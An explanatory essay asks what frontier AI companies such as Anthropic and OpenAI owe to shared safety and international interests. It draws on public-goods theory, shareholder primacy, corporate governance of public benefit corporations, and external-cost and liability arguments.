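# What AI companies owe to shared safety and to the common interest of nations

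## What a company's duty to shared safety would cover

A few companies, known as frontier developers, build the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models. They include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Their models answer questions, write software and increasingly carry out long tasks with little supervision. The companies keep the income from selling the use of their models. Safety research needs funding too, but its benefits reach well beyond the company that does it. When researchers at one company publish a way to detect a hidden fault in a model, every rival can use the method, and people who have never heard of the company face slightly less risk.

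People disagree about whether frontier developers owe a contribution to that common work, beyond taking care with their own products, and whether they also owe something to interests that nations share. Governments, universities and charities pay for AI safety too, so someone can believe that a company owes a contribution but not the whole cost.

### The work, and the ways to contribute to it

Shared safety is safety work that benefits more than the company that does it. A developer adds to shared safety when it publishes a test for dangerous knowledge of pathogens that any laboratory can run, whereas stopping its chatbot from misquoting a refund policy improves its own product. Much work falls between the two, since fixing a widely used model also protects people who never use it.

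Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) cover much of this ground in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, some of them employees of frontier developers. The main parts, with an example of each, are:

- published research, such as a filter that keeps weapons-related material out of the data on which developers train their models, and which other developers can adopt;
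- outside testing, such as the joint exercise of the American and British AI safety institutes, which Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) cite in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*;
- incident reports, such as a notice from a developer that attackers have used its model in a serious cyberattack, so that others can look for the same pattern;
- common standards, such as an agreed way to mark an image as the product of AI, where Bengio and colleagues see adoption as the main obstacle;
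- emergency coordination, such as a plan for shutting down an attack in which AI agents (systems that act on a user's behalf) from several companies take part.

A company's contribution to shared safety can be money, research, staff, computing power, access to its models, information, or restraint. Money is the easiest to count, though a large figure can mislead. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*, a news report on the company's registration for its stock-market listing, says that 5% of Anthropic's shares will go to an "Anthropic Public Benefit Fund". At the offer price, those shares are worth tens of billions of dollars. Only the money the fund spends on shared safety counts as a contribution to it, and a fund with that name could have many other purposes.

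Other contributions barely appear in a company's accounts. Lending computing power to university researchers has a market price, but opening a model to outside testers mostly requires the company to spend staff time and give up some secrecy. Sending an incident report costs almost nothing, but it can hurt the company because customers and rivals read it too.

Restraint means holding a model back, or training it more slowly, when the company could have earned money by going ahead. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised on the day the company's shares began trading in November 2026 to "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as confidence in their safety required, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The company and its investors bear the loss from a delay, while any gain in safety benefits everybody.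 Outsiders will find it hard to say how much a company has given up, since they rarely know what it would otherwise have released, or when.

### Moral, legal and self-imposed duties

People mean different things when they say that a frontier developer "owes" something to shared safety. A moral duty holds if the argument for it is sound, whether or not any legislature has acted. A legal duty exists where a regulator or court can compel a company to act or penalise it for failing to. Companies can also bind themselves by making a promise or writing a purpose into their charter.

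A company can have one of these duties without the others. Moran (2026) reports in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* that a coalition of advocacy organisations is suing Anthropic, alleging that it and other developers knowingly built models capable of causing catastrophic harm. A dismissal would settle a point of current law, but not whether the developers had breached a moral duty.

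Amodei's pledge is clearly a self-imposed duty. It binds Anthropic as promises ordinarily do, even if the company had no earlier duty to go slowly. But public shareholders would find it hard to enforce. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), the seven co-founders together hold 50.1% of the vote and a trust elects four of the seven directors, and the public shareholders cannot outvote either. A shareholder who thought the company had broken its word could complain and sell the shares, but could not vote the board out. Anthropic's chosen aims do have some legal footing, because it is a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter requires its directors to balance profit against a stated public purpose.

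Duties also differ in how precisely they specify what the holder must do. If a developer must report every serious incident to a named authority within three days, anyone with the dates can check whether it complied. A duty to support research that makes AI safer is much looser, because the company chooses the research, the amount and the year. Moral philosophers since Kant have called duties with this latitude imperfect duties. They are binding despite the name. Someone with a duty to help others may choose whom to help and when, but breaches it by never helping anyone. Similarly, a frontier developer that shared nothing, funded nothing and admitted no testers for ten years would be in breach, even though nobody could identify the day it happened.

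A duty that leaves a company discretion is easy to accept but hard to enforce. Amodei's promise leaves such discretion, because Anthropic itself decides how much confidence in a model is enough. Legislators could remove the discretion with a levy, a compulsory charge on an industry that pays for a named purpose, which would turn a loose duty to fund safety into a definite sum. But a levy would be poorly suited to a company whose most useful contribution was the time of a few specialists or a look inside its models, which no payment can replace.

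### The interests that nations share

The phrase "collective international interests" refers to preventing accidents that cross borders, agreeing on common standards, warning other countries of danger, and giving people in many countries access to the benefits of AI.

A company's duty to shared safety would cover accidents first, because no country can keep them out by acting alone. Bengio and colleagues point to models whose developers release the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for anyone to download. Risks from such a model spread across borders, and the developer cannot take it back. Bengio and colleagues also say research on managing risks is often an "area of mutual interest" for competing companies and countries, at least outside sensitive intellectual property. Common standards and early warnings matter for the same reason, because a country that learns of a new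 kind of attack from its neighbour has time to prepare.

The United States set a precedent in a much more hostile rivalry when, in the early 1960s, it gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, which prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues say this was possible because both sides saw the benefit of avoiding accidental escalation, and because the early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets.

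The second condition often fails for AI. Bucknall and colleagues say that cooperation on safety can speed up the development of dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information, or give a hostile partner the chance to plant a backdoor in jointly built infrastructure. They judge shared protocols and research into verification (ways of checking what another party is doing with AI) to be among the more suitable areas for cooperation. Their study doesn't measure the benefits of cooperation, so it cannot show that any exchange is worthwhile on balance. But the risks it describes give good reason to think that a duty towards other countries would stop well short of requiring a company to share everything it knows.

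Wide access to AI's benefits is a different sort of interest, because it concerns who gains from AI as well as who gets hurt. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative and partner organisations, describes a world in which a few countries drive development and many others mostly use what those few produce. Poorer countries may then see safety requirements as one more barrier to their growth. The paper compares this to the climate negotiations, where the same worry led governments to adopt the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities". Someone could accept that a company must help prevent accidents abroad and still deny that it owes anyone cheap access to its products. Wider access can also reduce safety, because it gives a capability to more people who would misuse it.

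### Public goods and free riders

A public good is something that one party can use without leaving less for others, and that people can't easily be stopped from using. A stable climate is a public good, and so is the eradication of a disease. Fish in the open ocean are not, because every fleet can reach them but each catch leaves fewer for the others. A satellite network is not one either, because it can serve one more customer at no loss to the rest, but its owner can cut off those who do not pay. A free rider is a party that enjoys a public good without contributing to it.

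Suppose three companies could all use a new safety measure, such as a test that catches a dangerous fault before release. The measure costs 100. It is worth 60 to each company, in accidents avoided and customers kept, and 200 to the public. Its total worth is 380, so paying for it would leave the world better off by 280. But a company that paid alone would spend 100 to gain 60, so if each company considers only its own profit and they make no agreement, none of them will pay for it.

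If Company A had far more customers to lose, the measure might be worth 120 to it, with the other numbers unchanged. A would then pay the whole 100 and still come out ahead, while B and C would benefit without paying anything.

| Net result if A pays the whole cost | A | B | C | Public | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The measure is worth 60 to each company | −40 | 60 | 60 | 200 | 280 |
| The measure is worth 120 to A and 60 to B and C | 20 | 60 | 60 | 200 | 340 |

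When all three companies gain equally from the measure, an agreement could get it funded. If they split the cost, each pays about 33 and comes out about 27 ahead. But two companies can fund it without the third. If A and B pay 50 each, they each come out 10 ahead, while C pays nothing and comes out 60 ahead. Each company therefore has a reason to wait for the other two to pay, and if two of them wait, the measure fails.

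The public gains 200 from a measure that costs 100, but none of its millions of members has a large enough stake to pay for it. A government could collect the money in taxes. The example therefore gives a reason to want the measure paid for, but leaves open whether companies or taxpayers should pay.

The economist Mancur Olson worked out the general condition in the 1960s. Let C be the cost of the good, V<sub>g</sub> its value to the whole group and V<sub>i</sub> its value to one member. That member's share of the gain is F<sub>i</sub> = V<sub>i</sub> / V<sub>g</sub>. The member has reason to pay alone when

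F<sub>i</sub> > C / V<sub>g</sub>,

which is the same as V<sub>i</sub> > C. Take the three companies as the group. When they gain equally, each has a third of the benefit, and the cost is 100/180, or 56%, of the group's gain; nobody reaches the threshold. When A gains 120, its share is 120/240, or 50%, and the threshold has fallen to 100/240, about 42%. Olson called a group with such a member "privileged". His general point is that the member who gains most tends to carry the group.

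Even a privileged group usually gets less of the good than would be best for it. Suppose a better version of the test costs another 50 and is worth a further 30 to A, 15 each to B and C, and 100 to the public. The improvement is worth 160 in all, but A would have to spend 50 to gain 30, so A stops at the basic version.

Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) applied this reasoning to nations in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*. Citing figures from NATO and the United Nations, they concluded that an alliance's members will spend too little on their common purposes and that the larger members will pay more than their proportional share. Some readers took this as proof that small members exploit large ones. An article on E-International Relations sets out replies to that reading: a large member can buy influence over the others with its spending, its own arms industry may profit, and it can use its forces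 for its own purposes. Frontier developers may be in a similar position. A company that pays for a common test has a say in what the test measures and might well choose something at which its own models do well, in which case part of its apparent contribution would be an ordinary business expense.

Olson's theory is about what self-interested parties will do. He cautioned that no moral conclusion follows from the logic alone, even though the word "exploitation" may suggest one. Under the theory, A would stop paying if its gain fell from 120 to 90, but it doesn't follow that stopping would be wrong. Anyone who thinks that A *ought* to pay because it gains most needs a separate moral argument for why gain creates that obligation.

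### The scale of the leading companies

Whether the AI industry contains a company like A depends partly on size, and revenue is growing fast. Bengio and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that revenue from frontier models had grown by over 400% in a year. Anthropic, one of the leading companies, had revenue of $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and about $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. Moran gives $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion in the same months of 2025. About half of the 2026 total, $16.96 billion, came in the third quarter, a pace of about $68 billion a year. The 2026 figures are interim and unaudited.

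Revenue is a poor guide to how much a company could spend on shared safety. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, The Tech Portal reports. It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. Revenue also doesn't measure how much a company gains from a particular safety measure, which is what matters in Olson's theory. A developer with high sales might have little to fear from a given fault. Still, a company with tens of billions in sales and a reputation to protect has more to lose from a serious accident than a small firm does, and there is very likely some safety measure that one of the largest developers would find worth paying for alone.

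### Which parts of AI safety are public goods

The three-company example assumes that the measure is a public good, but much of AI safety only partly fits the definition. Blomquist and colleagues regard the knowledge that safety research produces as the clearest fit. A technique for interpreting what happens inside a model loses nothing when another laboratory uses it, and although a patent or trade secret can restrict its use for a time, such techniques tend to spread. Testing protocols and procedures for responding to incidents also fit well. Computing power, research funds and skilled staff do not, because they are scarce and their owners can refuse to share them. An engineer working on one company's models, for example, is unavailable to other companies. A company that contributes staff or computing power therefore gives up something it could have used itself, even when anyone can use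 the resulting knowledge.

The hardest cases involve safety research that also makes models more capable. Blomquist and colleagues distinguish work that a company can share at little risk, such as tools for detecting harmful content or mechanisms for shutting a system down, from work that is hard to separate from general AI progress. The second group includes improvements in reliability and research on alignment, which aims to make models pursue the goals their developers intend. A company that publishes such work may help its rivals build stronger products. A company may also present an advance in capability as a contribution to safety, a practice known as "safety-washing". Relying on companies' own labels to count their contributions would reward this practice.

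A company's duty also depends on how the efforts of different parties combine. Some goods need only a single best shot. If one team finds a way to prove that a system is robust, everyone can use it. The example with company A is of this kind, and one rich company can pay for the work. Other goods depend on the weakest link. If one careless developer can cause an accident that harms people everywhere, A cannot prevent this by spending more on its own models. It can only help that developer improve or press for rules that bind it. A third group of goods, such as common standards, builds up from the efforts of many, and developers may undermine these by moving to countries with lighter rules. A duty to pay suits best-shot research fairly well. For weakest-link problems, a duty to make one's own systems safe matters more, and it falls as heavily on small developers as on large ones.

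Blomquist and colleagues offer all this as a research agenda, and they note that not every author agrees with every point. They explain why companies might underinvest in safety, but they don't measure whether companies do or by how much. They also see dangers in the idea they are examining. If the public comes to expect companies to pay for every advance and then share it, companies may invest less. And once safety is everybody's responsibility, the developers with the most power to secure it may more easily avoid blame. Blomquist and colleagues insist that broad cooperation must not make leading developers, or the states that host them, less accountable.

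That warning exposes a weakness in the three-company example. The example counts the public's 200 as a benefit, but the 200 could be harm that the companies' own models would otherwise cause. A factory that stops poisoning a river has not made a donation to the people downstream, and it would be odd to call them free riders for benefiting from its filters. Much of what frontier developers spend on safety goes towards controlling dangers in products they chose to build, and critics of the companies would dispute calling that spending a contribution to a public good.

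## The view that a company owes only lawful conduct and service to its owners

Shareholder primacy is the view that managers should serve the owners' interests within the law. Its best-known defence is *A Friedman doctrine*, by the economist Milton Friedman (1970). Friedman would have had no complaint about the factory's filters if the law required them or if they saved the owners money in the long run. But he would have said that a manager who fitted them purely for the sake of the river, at a cost to the business, was spending other people's money. On this view, a frontier developer should obey the law, compete without deception, pay for safety where it is good business, and leave anything further to governments.

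### Spending other people's money

Friedman argued that a company's owners employ its executives, usually to make as much money as possible within the rules of society. When an executive gives company money to a public cause, shareholders pay if profits fall, customers pay if the company raises prices, and staff pay if it holds down wages. Any of them could have given the money themselves, and might have picked a different cause or kept it. He therefore compared the executive to someone who levies a tax and decides how to spend it.

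Governments also raise and spend money for public purposes, but voters choose the legislators, separate officials spend the money, and courts settle disputes. A company executive who does this takes on all these jobs without being elected. Friedman added that shareholders get to choose executives only because executives work for them. He argued that executives who raise and spend money for public purposes are doing the work of civil servants, so the public should choose them.

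This argument fits AI quite well. Suppose a chief executive wants to spend $1 billion on shared safety. The money could fund tests for dangerous biological knowledge, research on how models work internally, or help for poorer countries preparing for cyberattacks. People disagree about which matters most, and running a successful company doesn't give the executive the authority to decide for them.

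Friedman also doubted that executives would spend the money well. His example was inflation, about which someone who makes and sells a product has no special knowledge. That doubt applies less to AI, because frontier developers employ many of the people who understand their models best. But he also asked how an executive could know the company's appropriate share of a public burden, and there is no agreed answer for AI.

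Milton Friedman expected readers to reply that some problems are too urgent to wait for legislation. He answered that people who say this have failed to persuade a majority of their fellow citizens and want to get their way by undemocratic means. That is a good answer when voters have considered a question and decided it, but a poor one when much of the harm would fall abroad, because American voters have no authority to accept a risk on behalf of Kenyans.

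Friedman's position allows more than its reputation suggests. He thought a large employer might sensibly spend money on its town if that attracted better staff. He would recommend that company A in the earlier example pay 100 for a safety test worth 120 to it. He also accepted that owners may want something other than profit, as the founders of a hospital do, and that a sole proprietor may give away as much as he likes.

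### If rivals do not pay

Friedman warned that customers and staff can leave a company with a social conscience for a less scrupulous one. In AI this could harm shared safety as well as the company. When A alone pays for a test that helps all three companies, B and C can put the money they save into chips and researchers. If A was the most careful of the three, paying for the test may have put a less careful company in the lead.

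Anthropic appears to take competitive pressure seriously. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a blogger's commentary on the company's stock-market prospectus, interprets the document as saying that Anthropic will not slow frontier development alone and expects to lose to its rivals unless it automates its own research. It attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 partly to customers' dislike of several of its models and to the strength of OpenAI's Astra. If that is right, customers switch quickly when a rival's product is better. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Sarah Kreps, a technology policy scholar at Cornell, says that competition from less restricted Chinese models might lead Anthropic and OpenAI to rethink their guardrails.

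Some critics think a company should stop anyway. *A frontier AI company should shut down*, a forum post, argues that governments and rivals would find it hard to ignore a very valuable company that closed because it thought its product might kill everyone. If closing meant losing the company's safety research, the company could instead spend its whole budget on that research until the money ran out. A commenter replied that an unscrupulous rival would advertise itself as the safe alternative and take the investors. Nobody can test either prediction unless a company makes the sacrifice, and the post puts the chance of that near zero.

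The competitive argument is strongest against long, costly restraint by one company. It is weak against sending an incident report or admitting a few outside testers, which cost far less than giving up a generation of models. Any developer can make the argument, including the careless one that the others fear. A company that believes it also has good reason to ask for rules that bind its rivals too, which Friedman would have considered the proper route.

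### What owners want besides profit

In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), Hart and Zingales accept that managers should serve the owners but deny that owners want only money. Many people pay extra for an electric car or fair-trade coffee. Someone who would spend $100 of their own to prevent $120 of pollution would presumably want a company they own shares in to do the same.

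Friedman's followers can reply that the company should make money and let its owners do good with their dividends. Hart and Zingales think this works only when the owners can repair a harm as cheaply as the company can avoid it. Their example is Walmart's sale of high-capacity magazines, which killers have used in mass shootings. A shareholder who cares about shootings could give dividends to a gun-control campaign, but ending the sales would probably achieve more.

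They put this in a simple model. A company chooses between a clean action, with profit π<sub>clean</sub>, and a dirty one, with a higher profit π<sub>dirty</sub> that also does damage d to other people. Each shareholder gives that damage a weight λ, from 0 for someone who ignores it to 1 for someone who counts it in full. A shareholder votes for the clean action when

π<sub>clean</sub> > π<sub>dirty</sub> − λd, or equivalently λ > (π<sub>dirty</sub> − π<sub>clean</sub>) / d.

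Suppose a developer can release a model now or spend three months testing it first.

| | Profit | Harm to others | Profit minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Test first | 80 | 0 | 80 |

Releasing now earns an extra 20 and does 50 of harm, so the threshold is 20/50, or 0.4. Any shareholder who counts harm to strangers at more than 40% of its full value will vote to test first, even though doing so lowers the company's profit.

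Suppose instead that the company gives 20 to a charity that does 20 worth of good. The threshold rises to 1, and a shareholder who gives strangers any less than full weight will vote against the gift. Hart and Zingales think Friedman was right here, because the company has no advantage over its owners in giving to charity and so should pay out the money and let them decide.

Shareholders can fund university research themselves, but they cannot let outside testers into a model, report an attack that only the company has seen, or hold back a release. Friedman's objection is therefore strongest when a company contributes to shared safety by giving money, and weakest when it contributes through access, information or restraint. Research by the company's own staff falls in between, because shareholders could pay others to do it, though those others might do it less well or charge more.

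In Hart and Zingales's model, people feel responsible only for what they help to decide. They will pay full price for shares in a dirty company if they have no say in its conduct, so the stock market won't necessarily reward a careful developer. Hart and Zingales therefore want shareholders to vote on company policy. As Chicago Booth's *Why Companies Shouldn’t Maximize Only Profits* points out, a vote would also guard against managers who pursue their own projects in the name of ethics, since shareholders who care only about profit could reject those projects. But the model doesn't estimate how many real shareholders would give up profit for AI safety, or how much profit they would give up.

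### Owners of the whole market, and limited liability

Shareholders can also have a financial reason to want contributions, because most large investors own shares in many companies. Suppose a pension fund owns 10% of each of the three companies, and A alone pays 100 for the test, which is worth 60 to each company. The fund loses 4 on A but gains 6 on B and 6 on C, for a net gain of 8. It gains more if it also owns shares in banks and hospitals that someone could misuse a model to attack.

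Managers who served diversified owners would avoid some failures of coordination, but Hart and Zingales warn that these managers could also exploit their joint monopoly power without any agreement. Diversified owners also have no financial reason to count harm to people who own no shares, a group that includes much of the world's population.

Shareholders also benefit from limited liability, the rule that they can lose no more than they invested. An opinion article on Common Dreams calls this a privilege the state grants on the assumption that insurance, regulation or compensation will deal with the harm a company does to others. Because no payment could compensate for a catastrophe, the article calls for licences and independent testing before release. This is a good reply to anyone who treats a company as a private arrangement among its owners. But it mainly supports conditions set by legislators,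 which Friedman could accept as part of the rules of the game. It leaves open whether a company should pay for the risk it creates even without such rules.

### What company law permits and requires

American courts give directors wide discretion. Under the business judgment rule, judges presume that directors acted in good faith, with adequate information and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. In 1968 an Illinois court dismissed a Chicago Cubs shareholder's suit over the club president's refusal to install lights for night games. The shareholder said the president was putting baseball tradition and the neighbourhood ahead of profit. The court said that a declining neighbourhood might hurt the club in the long run, and that it would not intervene without signs of fraud, illegality or a conflict of interest.

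Courts have ruled against directors who openly renounced profit. In 1919 the Michigan Supreme Court made Henry Ford's company pay a large dividend after Ford said that it had made too much money and should share the benefit with the public, though the court let his plans for expansion go ahead. In 2010 a Delaware judge ruled that Craigslist's directors could not defend a measure against a minority shareholder, eBay, by saying that they did not aim to maximise the company's value for its stockholders. Most large American public companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose corporation statute expressly allows donations for the public welfare. A conventional company such as Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, can therefore fund shared safety, and its lawyers can easily link that spending to its long-term interests.

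A public benefit corporation, a form Delaware created in 2013, has still more freedom. Its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit in its charter. The second comes close to stakeholder theory, the view that a company answers to everyone it affects. CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* describes the duty and its enforcement. The company must report on its progress at least every two years, but the law requires no independent audit. In a 2026 case, a Delaware judge ruled that directors of such a company, unlike conventional directors, need not take the highest reasonable price when they sell it. A board could therefore turn down a high offer from a buyer it considered reckless.

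Only shareholders can sue the directors for failing to balance these interests, and they must hold, alone or together, 2% of the stock or $2 million worth of it. Anthropic's shareholders would need only the $2 million, which bought about 20,600 shares at the closing price on the first day of trading, when 2% of the company was worth roughly $26 billion. People outside the company cannot sue over the public benefit, however badly its models affect them. A shareholder who does sue will probably lose if the directors were informed, had no personal interest in the decision and considered all three sets of interests. Courts have decided very few cases, so lawyers can only guess how much neglect of the public benefit a court would tolerate.

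### How Anthropic and OpenAI are built

The public benefit stated in Anthropic's charter is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. The company set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust to protect that aim. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trustees should have expertise in areas such as AI safety and national security, and no financial stake in the company.

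The Trust's majority on the board is less secure than it sounds. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* explains that the Trust elects three of the seven directors directly. It also nominates a fourth, who may hold the deciding vote, but the board's nominating committee must consent to that person's appointment or removal. The founders will probably control that committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and one of the founders, sits on it. The Trust can dismiss the chief executive only through the board.

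Earlier critics feared that stockholders could overrule the Trust, and *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* criticized the company for not publishing the details. The prospectus includes some of them. On thezvi's reading, the founders can overrule the Trust if employees support them, but the Trust will run the company once enough founders have left. So for now, the founders protect Anthropic's mission from outside investors, and the Trust is a limited check on the founders.

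OpenAI started as a nonprofit. Its business is now a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, controlled by the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which also makes grants. When OpenAI adopted this structure in October 2025, the Foundation received about 26% of the shares and the power to appoint and remove the Group's directors. Nearly the same people sat on both boards, so the Foundation's control was a weaker check than it would have been if the boards had different members. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, negotiated terms with OpenAI before the change, which gives public officials a way to influence the company that they lack at Anthropic.

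OpenAI's certificate of incorporation goes further than Anthropic's balancing duty on safety and security. CNA reports that on these questions the board must consider only the mission, not the interests of shareholders. When OpenAI scrapped the release of its latest model in September 2026 over security concerns, its directors did not have to show that the decision would be profitable. How much the rule covers depends on what the board counts as a safety question, since almost any decision about a frontier model is also a commercial one.

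The OpenAI Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, makes a more demanding promise, and few companies have ever promised to contribute so much to shared safety. OpenAI wrote that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence first, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project". Artificial general intelligence here means, roughly, AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. The Charter's example of a trigger is a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

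It would be hard to hold OpenAI to its promise. OpenAI decides which rival is safe enough and how close that rival has come, and a rival that has given nothing in return would struggle to enforce the promise as a contract. The safety rule in the certificate would help a board that wanted to keep the promise, because investors' losses would not count against the decision. It is unclear whether OpenAI's leaders still feel bound. OpenAI was acting as a competitor in October 2026, when, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), it was hurrying to secure money from investors before Anthropic's listing.

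### What a stock-market listing changes

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 brought in many new owners. They cannot easily raise Friedman's complaint about other people's money when the company spends on safety, because they were warned before they bought. The prospectus told them that the company might delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its public benefit, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes, and that its board might not resolve conflicts in their favour.

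The same document gives little assurance to people who invested because of the mission. The Los Angeles Times' critical column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) counts 42 uses of the term "Company Purpose" in 318 pages, and cites a statement that Anthropic cannot assure anyone it will achieve that purpose.

Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that Anthropic's public-benefit structure might put some investors off. But Anthropic sold its shares above the planned price range, and they ended the first day 17% higher, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Investors may be willing to accept lower returns for the sake of the mission, or they may not expect it to reduce their returns much.

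The Common Dreams article, published before the listing, predicts that the listing will make a slowdown harder, because once pension and index funds hold the shares, tens of millions of households will have a reason to oppose any pause. The argument about diversified owners supports the opposite conclusion, since those funds also hold the companies that an AI accident would damage. Whichever view they take, these shareholders cannot outvote the founders at Anthropic, so they would have to influence the company through politics or the share price.

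Anthropic's spending commitments probably put more pressure on it than its new shareholders do. The Tech Portal reports that $69.8 billion of its commitments for computing and other purchases is due within 12 months. That is more than half of the cash and short-term investments it held at the end of September. Anthropic must pay for much of the computing even if it doesn't use it, so a long pause would cut its income but leave most of its bills. But it signed many of these contracts before it listed, and the listing raised over $100 billion that could support it through a delay.

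The founders also have personal reasons to care about the share price. Together they hold about 10% of the company, worth some $150 billion at the offer price, according to The Paypers. They have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, so they would personally lose less if the price fell, but their charitable plans also depend on it. OpenAI may face similar pressures, as it could list as early as 2027.

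The law allows a frontier developer to contribute to shared safety, and company law hardly ever requires it to. Suppose A's directors vote to pay 100 for the test, which is worth only 60 to A. If A is a conventional company, they could defend the payment as a way to protect its reputation or head off harsher regulation, and a court would very likely accept that. They would be at legal risk if they announced that the shareholders' interests did not matter. If A is a public benefit corporation, they could say openly that they had put the public first, provided they had also weighed the shareholders' interests. If the directors instead voted to pay nothing, the shareholders of a conventional company would have no realistic claim. The shareholders of a public benefit corporation could sue, but a court would be unlikely to make the directors fund the test if they had properly considered the public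 benefit and decided to spend the money elsewhere. Directors who say the law prevents them from contributing are therefore usually wrong, as are critics who think a public-benefit charter obliges a company to contribute any particular amount.

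## The view that a company owes for the risk it creates

Milton Friedman left it to legislators to decide what companies should pay for the harm they do to others. Other people think a company owes for that harm even if no legislature has acted. They derive the duty from external costs, which are the harm or risk an activity imposes on uncompensated third parties. Under this view, what a developer owes depends on the danger its models pose and not on its wealth, so a rich developer with harmless models would owe nothing, and a small, loss-making one with a dangerous model might owe more than it could ever pay.

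In the three-company example, the public gained 200 from a safety test that cost 100. Suppose the 200 is harm that the companies' models would otherwise do, a third from each. If each company had to pay for its share of the harm, the test would save it about 67 in damages, on top of the 60 it gains anyway. Each would then have reason to pay the whole 100 alone.

### The polluter-pays principle

In environmental law, this idea is known as the polluter-pays principle, which holds that whoever causes pollution should bear its cost. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted it in 1972, mainly to stop its members from subsidising factories' pollution controls. Governments later extended it to the damage that remains after the controls are installed.

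People support the principle for two reasons. Economists point out that a factory that doesn't pay for the damage it causes will sell its goods too cheaply and make too many of them. Others think it unfair that people downstream should be harmed so that somebody else can profit. A tax on the factory would satisfy the economists even if the government spent the money elsewhere, but people who care about fairness would want at least some of it to reach those downstream.

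An AI catastrophe, unlike river pollution, may never happen. Supporters of the view reply that imposing a risk is already a wrong, or at least a burden on the people exposed to it. Someone who speeds through a village and hits nobody has still endangered the villagers. A common measure of the risk is expected harm, the probability of an accident multiplied by the damage it would do. For AI, that probability is hard to estimate because there is no record of past catastrophes.

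### Heath's market failures approach

The philosopher Joseph Heath offers a more general account of what companies owe, called the market failures approach. *The Implicit Morality of the Market and Joseph Heath's Market Failures Approach* (2019) explains that Heath justifies markets by their tendency to produce Pareto-efficient outcomes, in which no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off. Markets do this only under certain conditions, such as that prices reflect the full cost of a product and that buyers know what they are getting. A market failure occurs when such a condition does not hold.

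Heath agrees with Milton Friedman that companies may compete for profit, but thinks they may do so only within limits that the law doesn't fully capture. We let companies pursue profit because this usually benefits everyone. That reason doesn't apply when a company profits by leaving strangers with a risk it doesn't pay for, even if it acts legally.

According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Heath's *Morality, Competition, and the Firm*, the resulting duties include minimising negative externalities (external costs), reducing gaps in information between buyer and seller, and not opposing regulation that corrects market imperfections. A frontier developer would therefore have to test for dangerous capabilities even where no statute required it, tell customers about faults that only it could see, and refrain from lobbying against a well-designed safety law merely because it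 was expensive. This last duty matters for Milton Friedman's position too, because leaving the matter to legislators works much less well if companies spend money to block new laws.

Heath's critics say that efficiency is the wrong test. *What's the Point of Efficiency?* (2024) argues that even a perfectly competitive market can allow significant harms. For instance, if an AI product puts translators out of work, the harm comes through ordinary competition, so Heath's approach gives them no grounds for complaint. The article also argues that in real markets the approach is either too demanding or too lenient. A developer that had to eliminate every external cost could hardly release anything, but once Heath accepts less than full efficiency, it is unclear how far short of it a company may fall. These objections are serious for a complete theory of business ethics, but weaker against the narrower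 claim that a company should not profit from exposing strangers to a disaster.

### Why ordinary liability falls short

Courts already make companies pay for some of the harm they cause. Under a negligence rule, the victim must show that the company failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the company pays no matter how careful it was. If a company expects to pay for all the harm it does, it has reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

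The reasoning fails when the harm could exceed what the company owns. The economist Steven Shavell (2005) explains that such a company, which lawyers call judgment-proof, will take too little care and engage in the dangerous activity too often. Suppose a company with $50 billion in assets runs a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $10 billion. But the company can lose only its $50 billion, so it expects to pay 1% of that, or $0.5 billion, and other people bear the other 95% of the expected harm.

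Suppose the company could halve the risk by spending $1 billion. The precaution would prevent $5 billion of expected harm, but it would save the company only $0.25 billion in expected damages. A company that considered only its own finances would not take the precaution.

The company would also have little reason to buy full insurance. Shavell's earlier paper, *The judgment proof problem* (1986), gives the example of someone who would need $100,000 of cover but could escape $70,000 of the liability by being unable to pay. About 70% of the premium would cover liability that this person would never have had to pay. For the AI company, the proportion would be 95%.

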